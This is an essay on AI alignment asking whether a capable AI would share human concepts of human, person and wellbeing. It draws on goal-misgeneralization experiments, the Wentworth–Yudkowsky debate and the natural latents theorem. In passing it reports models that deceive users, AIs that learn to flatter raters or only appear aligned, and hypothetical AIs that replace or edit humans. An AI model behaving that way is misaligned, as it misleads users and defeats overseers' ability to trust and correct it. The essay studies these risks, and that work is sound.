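# Whether a capable AI would share our concepts of human, person and wellbeing, and whether its care would track them

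## The claim that care for people would stay aimed at people

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI that pursues what people intend, disagree about what a very capable AI would do with humanity if its training had gone partly wrong. Paul Christiano thinks such an AI could well keep a little kindness towards people, because it would have learned from human behaviour. He reckons humans would spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting what weaker creatures want. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagree. The web page for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, which they answer with "Not in the way that matters."

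An AI that cared only slightly about people could still do a lot for them. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, estimates that Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and expects a superintelligence to refuse even that. A millionth of the Sun's output would cover this share some two thousand times over. So if an AI cared at all, the outcome would probably depend less on how much it cared than on what it cared about. An AI that set aside a small share of its resources for "people" could use them for members of the species *Homo sapiens*, for whatever beings it classed as persons, or for wellbeing wherever that occurred.

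### The argument in three steps

The hopeful view comes down to a chain of claims:

1. Capable learners converge on the concept in question, because it helps them predict the world.
2. Training attaches the system's care to that concept and not to something that merely resembles it.
3. The concept goes on picking out the same beings as the system grows more capable.

All three claims have to hold. Someone who gave each claim a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give all three together a probability of about 0.51.

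An abstraction is a short summary of a complicated thing that keeps what matters for predicting other things. AISafety.info, which writes introductions to AI safety, gives the example of a wheel. Describing it atom by atom would take more than 10^26 numbers, but a few numbers, such as those describing its shape and rotation, are enough to work out how it will affect its surroundings. John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, holds that most human concepts are summaries of this sort and that a wide range of learners arrive at approximately the same ones. He includes "human" among these concepts, along with "tree".

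A learner often cannot observe the thing it summarises. A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers but does not observe, and uses to explain what it does observe. Someone who hears a voice on the phone, finds a photograph and reads a signature may explain all three by supposing that they belong to the same person. A neural network would encode that person in a representation, which is a pattern of internal activity that stands for something.

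Moral concepts may be much harder cases than wheels and rocks. AISafety.info treats any specific conception of value, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, as unlikely to be a natural abstraction, though it allows that some parts of human values might be. The AI safety researcher known as davidad is far more hopeful. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a 2026 exchange with Gabriel Alfour, he argues that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading language models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped what it means to be good. Alfour replies that no human or machine has found such an abstraction. He thinks a mind that had one could help settle questions about abortion, embryo selection or better constitutions, and he sees little help from language models on these questions.

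Davidad says his confidence returned largely through talking to the models. Alfour distrusts that kind of evidence because people adapt to whatever they spend their time with. It is also hard to see how an outsider could check it. Davidad concedes that models in 2026 still often try to deceive their users, and compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in the exam. So even on his account, a system can learn the concept well before it acts on it reliably.

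### Having a concept and caring about it

Care here means a lasting motive to protect or benefit something for its own sake. Having a concept of something does not guarantee this motive, just as two chess players can understand the board in the same terms but want opposite results. Training can also attach the motive to a proxy, something that accompanies the intended target in ordinary cases but is not the target.

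A small maze-solving network shows both problems. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself to earn more reward. The network steered a mouse through a maze and received a reward when the mouse reached a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right-hand part of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse still navigated the maze competently, but it often went to the top right-hand corner instead of to the cheese.

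Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, then examined the network's internal activity. They took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of them, and was more likely to do so when the cheese was close to the fork. Halfway through the network, 11 of its 128 channels (grids of internal activity) tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 trials when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. By raising a single value out of 32,768, they could often send the mouse to a spot they chose.

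The network therefore had a representation of the cheese that affected where the mouse went. But the cheese governed the mouse's behaviour only some of the time. Much of the rest of the time, its behaviour depended on a part of the maze where cheese used to be. The experiment shows that a system can represent the right thing and still pursue something close to it instead. It doesn't show how often larger systems go wrong in this way, and "care" is probably too strong a word for anything inside a network of 3.5 million parameters.

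*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward was not at fault in a companion experiment, in which an agent had to fetch a coin at the end of a video-game level. The agent earned its reward if and only if it took the coin, yet it still learned to run to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy may be simpler to learn than the target, or may offer more frequent signs of success, and that pursuing either one earns the same reward as long as the two coincide. They found a similar result where the proxy was a means to the target. An agent that was rewarded only for opening chests, and that had trained where keys were scarce, kept gathering keys it had no use for once keys were plentiful. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returned to this game, using levels with at most three chests within reach, and counted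 the keys that agents carried. The counts suggest that the agents were still skilled but were pursuing the wrong goal.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the coin game's training levels greatly reduced the problem, but this remedy is only partial. To apply it to care for people, developers would need to know in advance where the target and its proxies diverge, and have examples of those cases. That is easy for a coin but harder for people, because the proxies are less obvious (a user's approval, for instance, usually goes along with the user's benefit) and some of the cases that would separate them from the target, such as minds copied into computers, have not yet occurred.

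### Whether the concept keeps its reference

An ontology is the set of concepts a mind or model uses to describe the world, and minds revise their ontologies as they learn. English speakers once counted whales as fish. Someone who had promised to protect all fish, and then learned that whales are mammals, would have had to decide whether the promise still covered whales. An AI that came to describe the world with concepts people do not have would need to make similar decisions about what counts as a "person", perhaps many times.

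How much trouble to expect depends on why learners agreed. A natural abstraction is one that many kinds of learner arrive at because the structure of the world mainly determines it. A convergent abstraction is one that learners share because they had similar data, aims and limits, whether or not the world alone determines it. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the second term from biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but nearly the same shape, because all of them had to move fast through water. The shape also depends on having a spine, since squid and octopuses hunt in the same sea without one and look nothing like sharks.

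The post's example from machine learning is an image classifier that labels photographs of apples as people do. If someone makes very slight changes to a photograph, chosen for their effect on the classifier, it will confidently label the picture a toaster while a person still sees an apple. The classifier's concept matched the human one on natural photographs but not under optimisation pressure. Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for whatever scores highest on a concept, including unusual cases. Researchers could close much of this gap by requiring the classifier to give consistent answers when it saw the same image at several resolutions. An altered picture of an elephant then had to show green skin and spikes before the classifier labelled it a dinosaur, and those changes also make it look more like a dinosaur to people. A network could learn the human-like concept from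 ordinary images, but whether it did depended on how its designers had built it.

The concepts of goodness and of a person could each be natural or only convergent. If such a concept is natural, more capable systems should keep finding it, and the third step looks fairly safe. If it is only convergent, an AI's version could agree with ours in every test anyone thought to run, then diverge when a powerful system began to act on it. One commenter on the post doubted that the distinction is so sharp, arguing that practically every learner faces the pressures that matter most, to predict well and to save time and memory, so convergence under those pressures alone would be nearly as good as naturalness. That seems right, but it leaves open which concepts would arise from those pressures alone. The post takes no position on whether the moral concepts in current models are natural.

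### Human, person and wellbeing

The chain needs a specific concept, which could be "human", "person" or "wellbeing". A human is a member of the species Homo sapiens. A person is a being who counts morally in their own right, whatever they are made of. Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. In ordinary life the three go together. Almost every person a language model has read about was a human, and most writing about helping people concerns their wellbeing, so each concept is a good proxy for the other two, as the corner was for the cheese.

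An AI could keep biological humans alive and still fail to serve their welfare. On the If Anyone Builds It site, Soares and Yudkowsky imagine an AI that preserves people but edits them to suit its other preferences, much as humans might edit nature to remove mosquitoes that kill children. Another grants any wish within some limit of energy and matter, and all but the most cautious people ruin their lives. A third governs humanity forever by the values of the 2020s. The site's *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* adds an AI that values people as historical relics. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these cases as illustrations, not forecasts. Their larger objection is that the right kind of care is a narrow target.

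An AI that cares for persons might still fail to protect humans, depending on what it counts as a person. If it counted all life forms nearly equally as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous animals. If it counted a digital copy of a brain as the same person, it might scan everyone and treat the bodies as spare material. Some philosophers would accept the copies as persons, so readers may disagree about whether this outcome is a success or a massacre. Caring about persons in general also doesn't mean favoring the ones alive now. Soares observes in *but why would the ai kill us* that horses outlived their economic use because some humans enjoy having them around. For humans to survive for the same reason, an AI would have to enjoy having us around more than whatever "puppets" it could build out of our bodies.

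The concept of wellbeing doesn't specify whose wellbeing matters, so a system that cared only about the total amount could produce it in minds designed for the purpose rather than in people. People also disagree about whether humans should come first. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a discussion of davidad's views, reports that he believes some current systems would more likely than not benefit "humanity and all beings" as they improve, and remarks that this aim is not obviously good to everyone. Someone who wants AI to protect humans is hoping it will have a different concept from the one needed to serve all beings.

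Instead of defining wellbeing, designers might build an AI to help people do whatever they are trying to do. Soares and Yudkowsky grant that this would be easier than listing every human value. The AI would still need the right notion of who those people are, and it would need to distinguish wants that express what they are trying to do from passing spite.

### Three questions for the evidence

Biologists, anthropologists, psychologists and philosophers have studied these categories for their own reasons, and machine-learning researchers have begun to look for them inside neural networks. Their findings bear on three questions that matter to the chain.

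It matters whether learners reach the category independently. Two language models trained on the same web pages will share many concepts for that reason alone, so their agreement is weak evidence that the world determines the concept. Evidence from infants, distant cultures and networks that have seen only images is stronger, though infants and people in distant cultures still have human brains in common.

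Nearly everyone can tell that a neighbour is a person and a tree is not, but they may not agree about embryos, extinct relatives of our species or digital copies of people. An AI able to create new kinds of being would meet such hard cases far more often than people do now.

The apple classifier worked on ordinary photographs but failed when something optimised for its category. A concept of wellbeing that works well as a survey question could fail in the same way once a system had the power to push people's answers as high as possible.

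These questions test the first and third steps of the chain, but not whether training attaches care to a concept. Evidence on that has to come from how systems act when the concept and its proxies would lead to different choices.

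## Wentworth's argument that "human" is a natural abstraction, and Yudkowsky's objection

John Wentworth set out the hopeful argument in a 2020 post, *Alignment By Default*. He asked what would happen if developers just kept improving deep learning with more data and computing power, using whatever seemed to work. He thought there was about a 10% chance they would produce an aligned AI anyway.

### From molecules to "tree"

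Suppose a computer simulated every molecule in a forest. The simulation could predict anything the trees would do, but it would have no label for them. Someone who wanted to use it to protect trees would first have to work out which arrangements of molecules were trees. Similarly, a molecule-by-molecule model of some humans could predict everything they did because of their values without giving anyone a way to point to those values. Wentworth calls the missing translation an embedding. He thinks the hard part is finding it, rather than building a model that predicts well.

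Some neural networks learn only to predict data, without being told what to look for, and still develop a simple internal marker for "tree". The marker may be one neuron (a single unit of the network), one channel, or a direction in the network's space of internal activity along which one concept varies. The forest simulation shows that accurate prediction doesn't require such a marker, so Wentworth infers that something about the networks produces it. That something can't be very unusual, because the markers appear in networks with different designs and different training data.

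Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" summarises what matters far away. The air between a tree and an observer drowns out information about the exact position of each molecule in the bark, but not facts such as the tree's height. He calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises all the information about a thing that is relevant to anything far away, and if the summary doesn't depend much on what counts as "far away" (the natural latents theorem later made a version of this idea exact). A network can't keep track of every molecule, so it does better by keeping the summary.

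The conclusion therefore depends on the learner's limits as well as on the world. A system with unlimited memory would not need the summary, and Wentworth makes his prediction only for the foreseeable future. One reviewer of the post added that the learner's built-in tendencies matter too. Brains and image networks are both biased toward patterns that recur and hold together in space and time, so neither has a ready concept of "head or thumb but not any other body part". People can form that concept if asked, which suggests that naturalness comes in degrees.

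### From "tree" to "human", and from "human" to values

Wentworth argues that "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way that "tree" is. "Tree" summarises what we can learn from one tree about distant trees, and "human" summarises what we can learn from one human about distant humans. He calls the similarity "pretty obvious" and doesn't test it, but it is plausible, since a doctor who learns where the liver is in one patient can expect to find it in the same place in patients on another continent.

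In the comments on *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth offers a rough check for whether a concept is natural. Someone sees five pictures of trees, then five more pictures, only some of which show trees. If people can pick out the trees without a definition, the concept is probably natural. "Human" would surely pass, but the check relies on human judges, so it provides little evidence about learners unlike us.

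Wentworth treats values as a property of humans rather than as objects, just as a branching pattern is a property of trees. He expects the information in the concept "human" to split roughly into parts, one of which is what humans value. One objection is that evolution assembled human values from a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. He replies that trees are just as jumbled inside, and "tree" is still a natural abstraction. He also notes that all the information about a person's values is physically in the person. Evolutionary fitness, by contrast, depends partly on an organism's surroundings, and people usually get that concept wrong until they see a formal definition.

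Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple embedding of human values. Most of his doubt was about how to treat the properties of natural abstractions and whether natural abstraction was the right way to think about the subject.

Wentworth later narrowed the claim. He is confident that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, since people care about trees, cars and other humans, not about quantum fields. He is much less sure about the values themselves, because cultures differ far more over values than over what a tree is. He complained that almost everyone he had talked to about the post had missed this distinction, but the mistake is understandable because the post does speak of an embedding of "human values". In another comment he raised his confidence in the narrower claim to at least 85%.

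With this correction, the argument still applies well to "human", since other humans are among the things people care about, but less well to "wellbeing", because disagreements about how a life should go are often disagreements about values.

### How training could attach the AI to the right concept

An AI with a concept of human values would still have to act on it. One reviewer compares training an AI on examples to meeting a stranger who speaks another language and points at two power outlets. You would assume the stranger meant power outlets, not places to keep a screwdriver away from. Similarly, an AI that already had a prominent concept of human values might need only a few examples to settle on it. A second reviewer agrees that the AI would need fewer labelled examples, because it would already have learned much from unlabelled data. But it would still need some, and those examples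 could mislead it.

Training data could mislead an AI about human values because any record of what people want is only a proxy. Suppose developers train an AI on people's ratings of its answers. Raters get tired, overlook mistakes and like flattery. The AI could earn high ratings by using its concept of human values to work out what people want, but it would usually score better by modelling how the raters behave, including their mistakes.

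Wentworth hopes the ratings will be good enough to point the AI toward human values, but too noisy to reveal the raters' particular habits. The AI would then do well by using the model of human values it already had as a stand-in for the developers' imperfect measure of them.

A made-up example shows how narrow this window could be. Suppose raters give flattering answers an extra 0.1 points on average, and individual ratings vary at random by about 1 point. An average of 25 ratings would be off by about 0.2 points, enough to hide the bonus for flattery, but an average of 10,000 would be off by only 0.01, which would reveal it. So noise protects the right concept only while ratings are scarce, and developers who collected more to improve the AI might close the window without noticing. Wentworth grants that the window may not exist. He also thinks most training objectives are so poor that even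 a little data would teach the AI to tell them apart from real human values.

For these reasons he gave training only a 10–20% chance of working this way, assuming the simple embedding exists. Multiplying that by 70% gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. He put the long-run chance at perhaps half that, when the first aligned AI would have to align its successors and nobody could be sure it was aligned itself.

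Most of his pessimism is therefore about the training rather than the concept. Developers might find a good objective by trial and error, keeping the AIs that seem to do what people want, but this would also favour AIs that only appear to do so. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in the comments that the concept being natural helps little here, because an AI that doesn't care about the concept can still use it to work out what good behaviour would look like.

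### Yudkowsky's objection

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (June 2024), Wentworth looked for one belief that would explain most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He guessed that Yudkowsky rejects natural abstractions and expects AIs to think in concepts fundamentally different from ours. If AIs do think that way, translating "human" into an AI's concepts might take a description so long that developers could not instil it accurately. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would then care about its own version of "humans", and would replace us with something that fitted that version and took fewer resources. Wentworth gave Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being right about this, and said that if he is, a 99% chance of doom seems reasonable.

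Yudkowsky replied the next day with a less extreme view than Wentworth had guessed. He expected some overlap in concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected less overlap in concepts about action, and the least in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the thinker's own internals. His example is "easy to understand", which depends on the mind doing the understanding. An AI with nothing like effort might not have the concept at all, and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them. Yudkowsky counts human values as heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

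The commenter Martin Randall pointed out that this is far from Yudkowsky's position in 2022, when he described an AI's thoughts as utterly alien. It is also hard to apply. When a reader asked for examples, someone offered "appealing" as a reflective concept and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective ones. But even marriage is debatable, because after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest may say that a couple were never married while their neighbours say that they were.

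Values are easier to classify. Another commenter noted that much of what people want for its own sake concerns their own experiences, such as being happy or free of pain, or having some control over their own futures. A robot built only to reduce blue in the world would want none of these things for their own sake.

The obvious reply is that people's inner workings are part of the AI's environment. One commenter argued that predicting a system that depends on human behaviour requires predicting humans, which is done efficiently by treating them as pursuing goals. An AI that predicted people well should therefore represent their values fairly explicitly. Ebenezer Dukakis similarly thought he could learn what extraterrestrials valued and found easy to understand without using whatever he uses to reflect on himself. *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human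 values?* applies the idea to language models. Its author can't imagine how a model could predict the whole internet without at least fuzzy versions of concepts such as betrayal and fairness.

About a year and a half after the exchange, Wentworth gave a more cautious answer of his own. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as people do. But he thought "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for anything that has to predict humans. People could then use such concepts in alignment, as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about them automatically.

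A sceptic in the thread objected that what people pursue is often very different from what they say they value. Someone may say that health matters most to him but spend every evening on the sofa. Which would the AI treat as his values? The first commenter replied that a good predictor would represent both, because people's ideas about themselves also influence what they do. The predictor might even represent what he would want if he thought more carefully, just as knowing the right answer helps a teacher predict students' mistakes in mathematics.

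That is a good reply if the question is whether the AI would understand him. But it leaves the AI with at least three versions of his values, all useful for prediction, and prediction doesn't determine which one to serve.

### An AI that simulates quantum fields

In the same thread, Wentworth gave a more extreme example, partly as devil's advocate. He described an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields, the basic quantities of particle physics. Its model contains people, because it contains the fields that make them up, but the AI never uses the concept "human". To give it a goal involving humans, its designers would have to specify humans in terms of quantum fields.

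A commenter doubted this, arguing that an AI that could talk to people could surely use our concepts when it needed them, much as a physicist can solve a mechanics problem without using relativity. Wentworth replied that the AI would not need them, because it could simulate the effects of each sound it might play through a speaker and choose the sounds that led to the result it wanted. It could pass an exam by predicting which marks on the page would lead the examiner to award a point.

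Wentworth argues that an AI's lack of our concepts matters even if it does everything as well as it would with them, because it does well by its own goal, which is also expressed in its own concepts. Suppose its owners ask it to improve a company in a way they would accept after long deliberation. In unusual circumstances, its concept of "accept" could differ greatly from theirs. The commenter thought the AI could avoid this problem by predicting what a human would say if asked.

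Another participant thought this would work only while there was a real person to predict. Suppose the AI learns to match the moral judgements of a philosopher who is in the room during training. It might have learned to model the philosopher's beliefs, or to predict the vibrations in the patch of air that carried the philosopher's voice. Either would fit the training data perfectly. Once the philosopher leaves, that air no longer carries moral judgements, but the AI could keep acting on whatever vibrations it finds there. This is the same problem as in the mouse and cheese example, except that here the AI's predictions are flawless. Dukakis replied that developers could perhaps keep someone present at all times, and that much of the worry was just that training might not carry over to new situations.

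No one expects to build this AI. A human body has something like 10^28 atoms, and even the participant who defended the example called it computationally intractable. The example is Wentworth's forest simulation with a goal added, and it supports a point he had already made, that prediction alone doesn't force a system to have the concept "tree" or "human". A system needs such concepts when its computing power is limited, so the example tells us little about AIs that have to work within such limits. Some researchers think that much better prediction would push an AI towards concepts unlike ours, even on realistic hardware.

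### "Human" and "values" taken separately

Wentworth's argument mostly holds for "human". An AI with limited computing power that has to predict a world full of people will almost certainly have some concept of them. Yudkowsky's point about reflective concepts hardly applies, because whether something is human doesn't depend on how the AI's own mind works. "Human" seems closer to "electron" than to "easy to understand" by his own test.

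The argument is weaker for borderline cases. A natural abstraction summarizes only what makes a difference far away, so an imitation that affected its surroundings just as a human does would fit the summary equally well. The AI's concept might therefore not distinguish a human from an imitation that felt nothing. One commenter was less worried about replacements, since a person copied into a computer might still be human in every way the commenter cared about.

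Yudkowsky's objection applies more strongly to "person", because where someone draws its boundary depends partly on what they care about. An AI could predict perfectly which beings people would call persons and still act on a different boundary.

The statement that human values are natural can mean that any intelligence would form a concept of them, or only that an intelligence dealing with humans would. A commenter on another post illustrated the difference with shapes. Alien civilisations would probably all have a concept of a sphere, even if they never met us. They would have no reason to think of the exact shape of a human body until they dealt with humans, and then they would soon need a word for it. Human values are probably like the body shape. An AI trained on human data should learn them, but that is no reason to expect an AI to arrive at them as its own goals.

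Even the weaker claim assumes that "human values" is one thing to learn. The first reviewer of *Alignment By Default* distinguished two meanings of the phrase. One is the conclusion an ideal philosopher would reach after very long reflection. The reviewer argued that this is not a natural abstraction in any useful sense, since they could look at ten examples of it and not recognise them. The other is the ordinary meaning, which the reviewer considered easy to learn from text but so full of contradictions that they would not want to live with an AI that maximised it.

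A concept can also seem natural when nothing fits it. The commenter Vaniver gave the example of a voting rule that meets all the conditions in Arrow's theorem. Each condition looks reasonable, but the theorem proves that no rule can meet them all. "What humanity as a whole values" could be another such concept. Wentworth replied that a learner would at least never see data suggesting that such a voting rule existed.

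Wentworth now says he is agnostic about whether human values are a natural abstraction. He thinks niceness and cooperation are better candidates, though perhaps only in a world where most minds are human. He hopes researchers can settle such questions by experiment before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

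## When two minds must share a concept: the natural latents theorem

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) replaced part of Wentworth's informal argument about trees with a theorem about when one mind's concept must be recoverable from another's.

The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who study the same surroundings and make identical predictions about two things they can both observe. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the point that two theories can fit the same observations and still describe the world in entirely different terms, so Alice may explain what she sees with one latent variable and Bob with another. Alice wants a guarantee that, whichever variable Bob uses, anyone who knew its value could work out the value of hers. If Alice is a person, Bob is an AI and Alice's variable is "human", the guarantee would mean that the AI's model of the world contains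 the information in our concept.

### Mediation and redundancy

The theorem uses two conditions. Call the observations X₁ and X₂ and the latent variable Λ.

The first condition is mediation. Once someone knows the latent, neither observation gives any further information about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

With a loaded die, for example, a run of sixes makes another six more likely, but only because it is evidence of how the die is loaded. Someone who already knew the loading would learn nothing about later rolls from earlier ones.

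The second condition, redundancy, holds when each observation alone is enough to work out the latent. For example, almost any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle shows the bicycle's colour. Real observations usually leave some doubt, which Wentworth and Lorell measure by entropy, written H and counted in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a nearly certain outcome has almost none. A latent Λ is redundant to within an error ε if H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every observation Xᵢ.

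The documentation of dit, a software package for information theory, describes a game that captures the strict version of redundancy. Each player sees one of the observations and, without communicating, must always write down the same symbol as the others. Their goal is to make that symbol as informative as possible.

A natural latent meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. The temperature is redundant because you can estimate it precisely from any one chunk of the gas. It also mediates, because collisions scramble everything else, so once you know the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk give you practically no information about those in a distant chunk.

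The gas example also suggests why a much more capable mind might use the same concept. Suppose someone has to predict the velocity of one molecule a long time from now. With near-perfect measurements and enormous computing power, they could simulate every collision. Anyone with less can only give a spread of likely velocities, which depends on the temperature. A superintelligence that couldn't run the full simulation would make the same forecast as a physicist.

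### Why Bob's variable must contain Alice's

If Bob's latent mediates between the two observations, then X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is fixed. If Alice's latent is redundant, she can still work it out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and both must give the same answer. Two independent dice can always match only if every face of both dice has the same number. So Alice's latent can take only one value once Bob's is fixed, which means Bob's determines hers.

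When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up. If Bob's latent mediates to within ε_med and Alice's is redundant to within ε_red, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most ε_med + 2ε_red. The redundancy error counts twice because the proof involves recovering Alice's latent twice, once from each observation.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair, and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits. The flips are exactly independent given the bias, so the bias determines Carol's first result to within about 0.12 bits.

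The main theorem is that, when Alice's latent mediates, she has her guarantee if and only if her latent is also redundant, which makes it a natural latent. The argument above proves the "if" direction. For the "only if" direction, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ accounts for everything it shares with X₂, or he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so she must be able to work out her latent from either observation alone, which is what redundancy requires.

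The theorem guarantees only that Bob's latent determines Alice's, so Bob's may also contain a great deal that Alice's doesn't. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they carry the same information.

### "Human" and "wellbeing" in numbers

An example with made-up numbers, not taken from Wentworth and Lorell, shows how differently the theorem applies to two of the concepts at issue. Suppose half the cases a learner meets are human and half are not, and the learner can tell which is which from either a face or a DNA sample, with an error rate of 0.1%. Either one leaves about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the label "human".

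Now suppose that half of a group of people have high wellbeing and half have low wellbeing. A person's own report of their wellbeing and a friend's report of it are each wrong 25% of the time. Either report alone leaves about 0.81 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty.

If Bob's latent mediates perfectly between faces and DNA, it can leave at most 0.023 bits of uncertainty about the label "human", about as much as a test that is wrong once in 450 cases. For wellbeing, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.62 bits. Uncertainty about whether wellbeing is high or low can't exceed one bit, so this limit rules out nothing, and Bob's latent might not track wellbeing at all.

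A learner also has more incentive to learn the concept "human" than the concept of wellbeing. If the errors are independent and each observation is a yes-or-no verdict, a learner without the concept "human" would lose about 0.98 bits of information each time it predicted the DNA verdict from the face. A learner without the concept of wellbeing would lose only about 0.05 bits each time it predicted the friend's report from the person's own, so if its memory were limited, it might reasonably not learn the concept.

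Pooling the evidence could help. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this for dice, because one roll reveals little about the loading, but the first 500 rolls and the last 500 each reveal it well. Similarly, the majority verdict of 25 independent reports, each with a 25% error rate, would be wrong only about 0.3% of the time. But reports about wellbeing are unlikely to be independent. If someone always puts on a cheerful face, their own reports and their friends' reports will all be too high. Collecting more reports won't correct that error, and will only measure more precisely how happy the person seems.

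The label "human" alone fails mediation because, among humans, a face and a DNA sample are still correlated through sex and ancestry. If faces reliably showed sex, sex alone would account for almost one bit of shared information among humans, nearly ninety times the 0.011 bits above. A natural latent over faces and DNA would have to include sex, ancestry and probably much else about how genes shape a face.

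The first half of the argument holds despite this failure, because it requires only that Alice's latent be redundant, and the label "human" is. Any latent that accounts for the whole link between faces and DNA must therefore still contain the label, but it will also contain many other facts, and the theorem doesn't identify the label as the part that matters.

### What the theorem assumes

Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the two observations, though they may disagree about everything else. One reader of the paper concluded from this that if a superintelligence predicts some part of the world only slightly better than people do, there should be an approximate translation between its concepts and ours for that part. Wentworth answered that the theorem doesn't always hold when predictions differ slightly, but that a related version, built on a different theory of prediction,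 does.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives the counterexample of a communication line that carries a million bits. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost sure that the line is broken and the output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. By a standard measure their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, since that much evidence would convert either of them to the other's view. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he sees no connection between input and output to explain. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

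Several readers thought the example was less worrying than it sounds. Alice and Bob hold directly opposed theories of the line, and people do sometimes change their concepts drastically after a little decisive evidence, as scientists may after reading one short paper. The post also offers a partial fix, a particular method of building latents that makes Alice and Bob agree to within roughly 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the message. But an AI that knew much more than people about some subject could disagree with them by far more than 50 bits, and the theorem would then give no guarantee.

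Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same observations. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of Wentworth's earlier work, shows how much this matters with the example of two particles on a line that are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. The position of either particle reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could instead describe the same system by the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them, and then the redundant information disappears.

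Wentworth replied that causes act locally, which strongly favours one way of dividing up the universe. He argued that it would make no sense to use variables that mix five distant patches of space. His critics doubted that this settles the matter, since physicists routinely describe many particles by their centre of mass. The reply seems good enough for "human", because bodies are compact and hold together, and any learner with eyes will probably treat two bodies as two things. It is less clear how to divide the evidence about a person's wellbeing. It could be divided by moment, year, feeling or achievement, and these units needn't share the same latent.

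Finally, a natural latent has to exist, and usually an exact one doesn't. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates the two conditions to older ideas in information theory. Peter Gács and János Körner measured how much information two observers can each extract separately and be certain to agree on. Aaron Wyner measured how much information is needed to account for everything the observations share. An exact natural latent exists only if the two quantities are equal, and in general they are not.

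*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) describes Alice and Bob watching a room through cameras in opposite corners, where the natural latent is supposed to be what is in the room. One percent of noise is enough to destroy an exact latent. Suppose a lamp is either on or off, and one camera gets it wrong in one frame out of a hundred. Then Alice and Bob can't be certain of agreeing on anything about the lamp, so they share no exact latent. In practice, whether they share a concept depends on how large the errors are, which is why the gap between 0.011 and 0.81 bits matters.

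A looser form of natural latent can contain random noise of its own. It counts as redundant if, given one observation, the other adds no information about the latent. Researchers can test for this form in data more easily. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that wherever a loose natural latent exists, a strict one exists with a comparable error, but their proof had a fatal flaw. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026) gives a new proof. Researchers who detect a loose natural latent can therefore infer that a strict one, the kind the main theorem covers, also exists.

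### Information and usable concepts

Even where the theorem applies, it covers only whether information is present, not whether anyone can recover it in practice. Chan and colleagues had objected to the earlier results on this ground. Encryption can make a message practically impossible to recover while preserving all of its information, and the theorem would still count the original as a function of the encrypted version. An AI could likewise contain everything needed to work out who is human in a form that its developers could never decode. Wentworth fully agreed with the objection in 2023 and said the problem had become his main line of work. Wentworth and Lorell still describe the result as translatability "in principle", and leave it to the agents to find out which words refer to which latents.

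The proof allows Bob to use X₁, the raw observation, as his latent. An AI that only stored a photograph of every face would satisfy the theorem, since the photographs determine who is human, but it would have no concept of a human. The same is true of Wentworth's imagined AI that simulates quantum fields.

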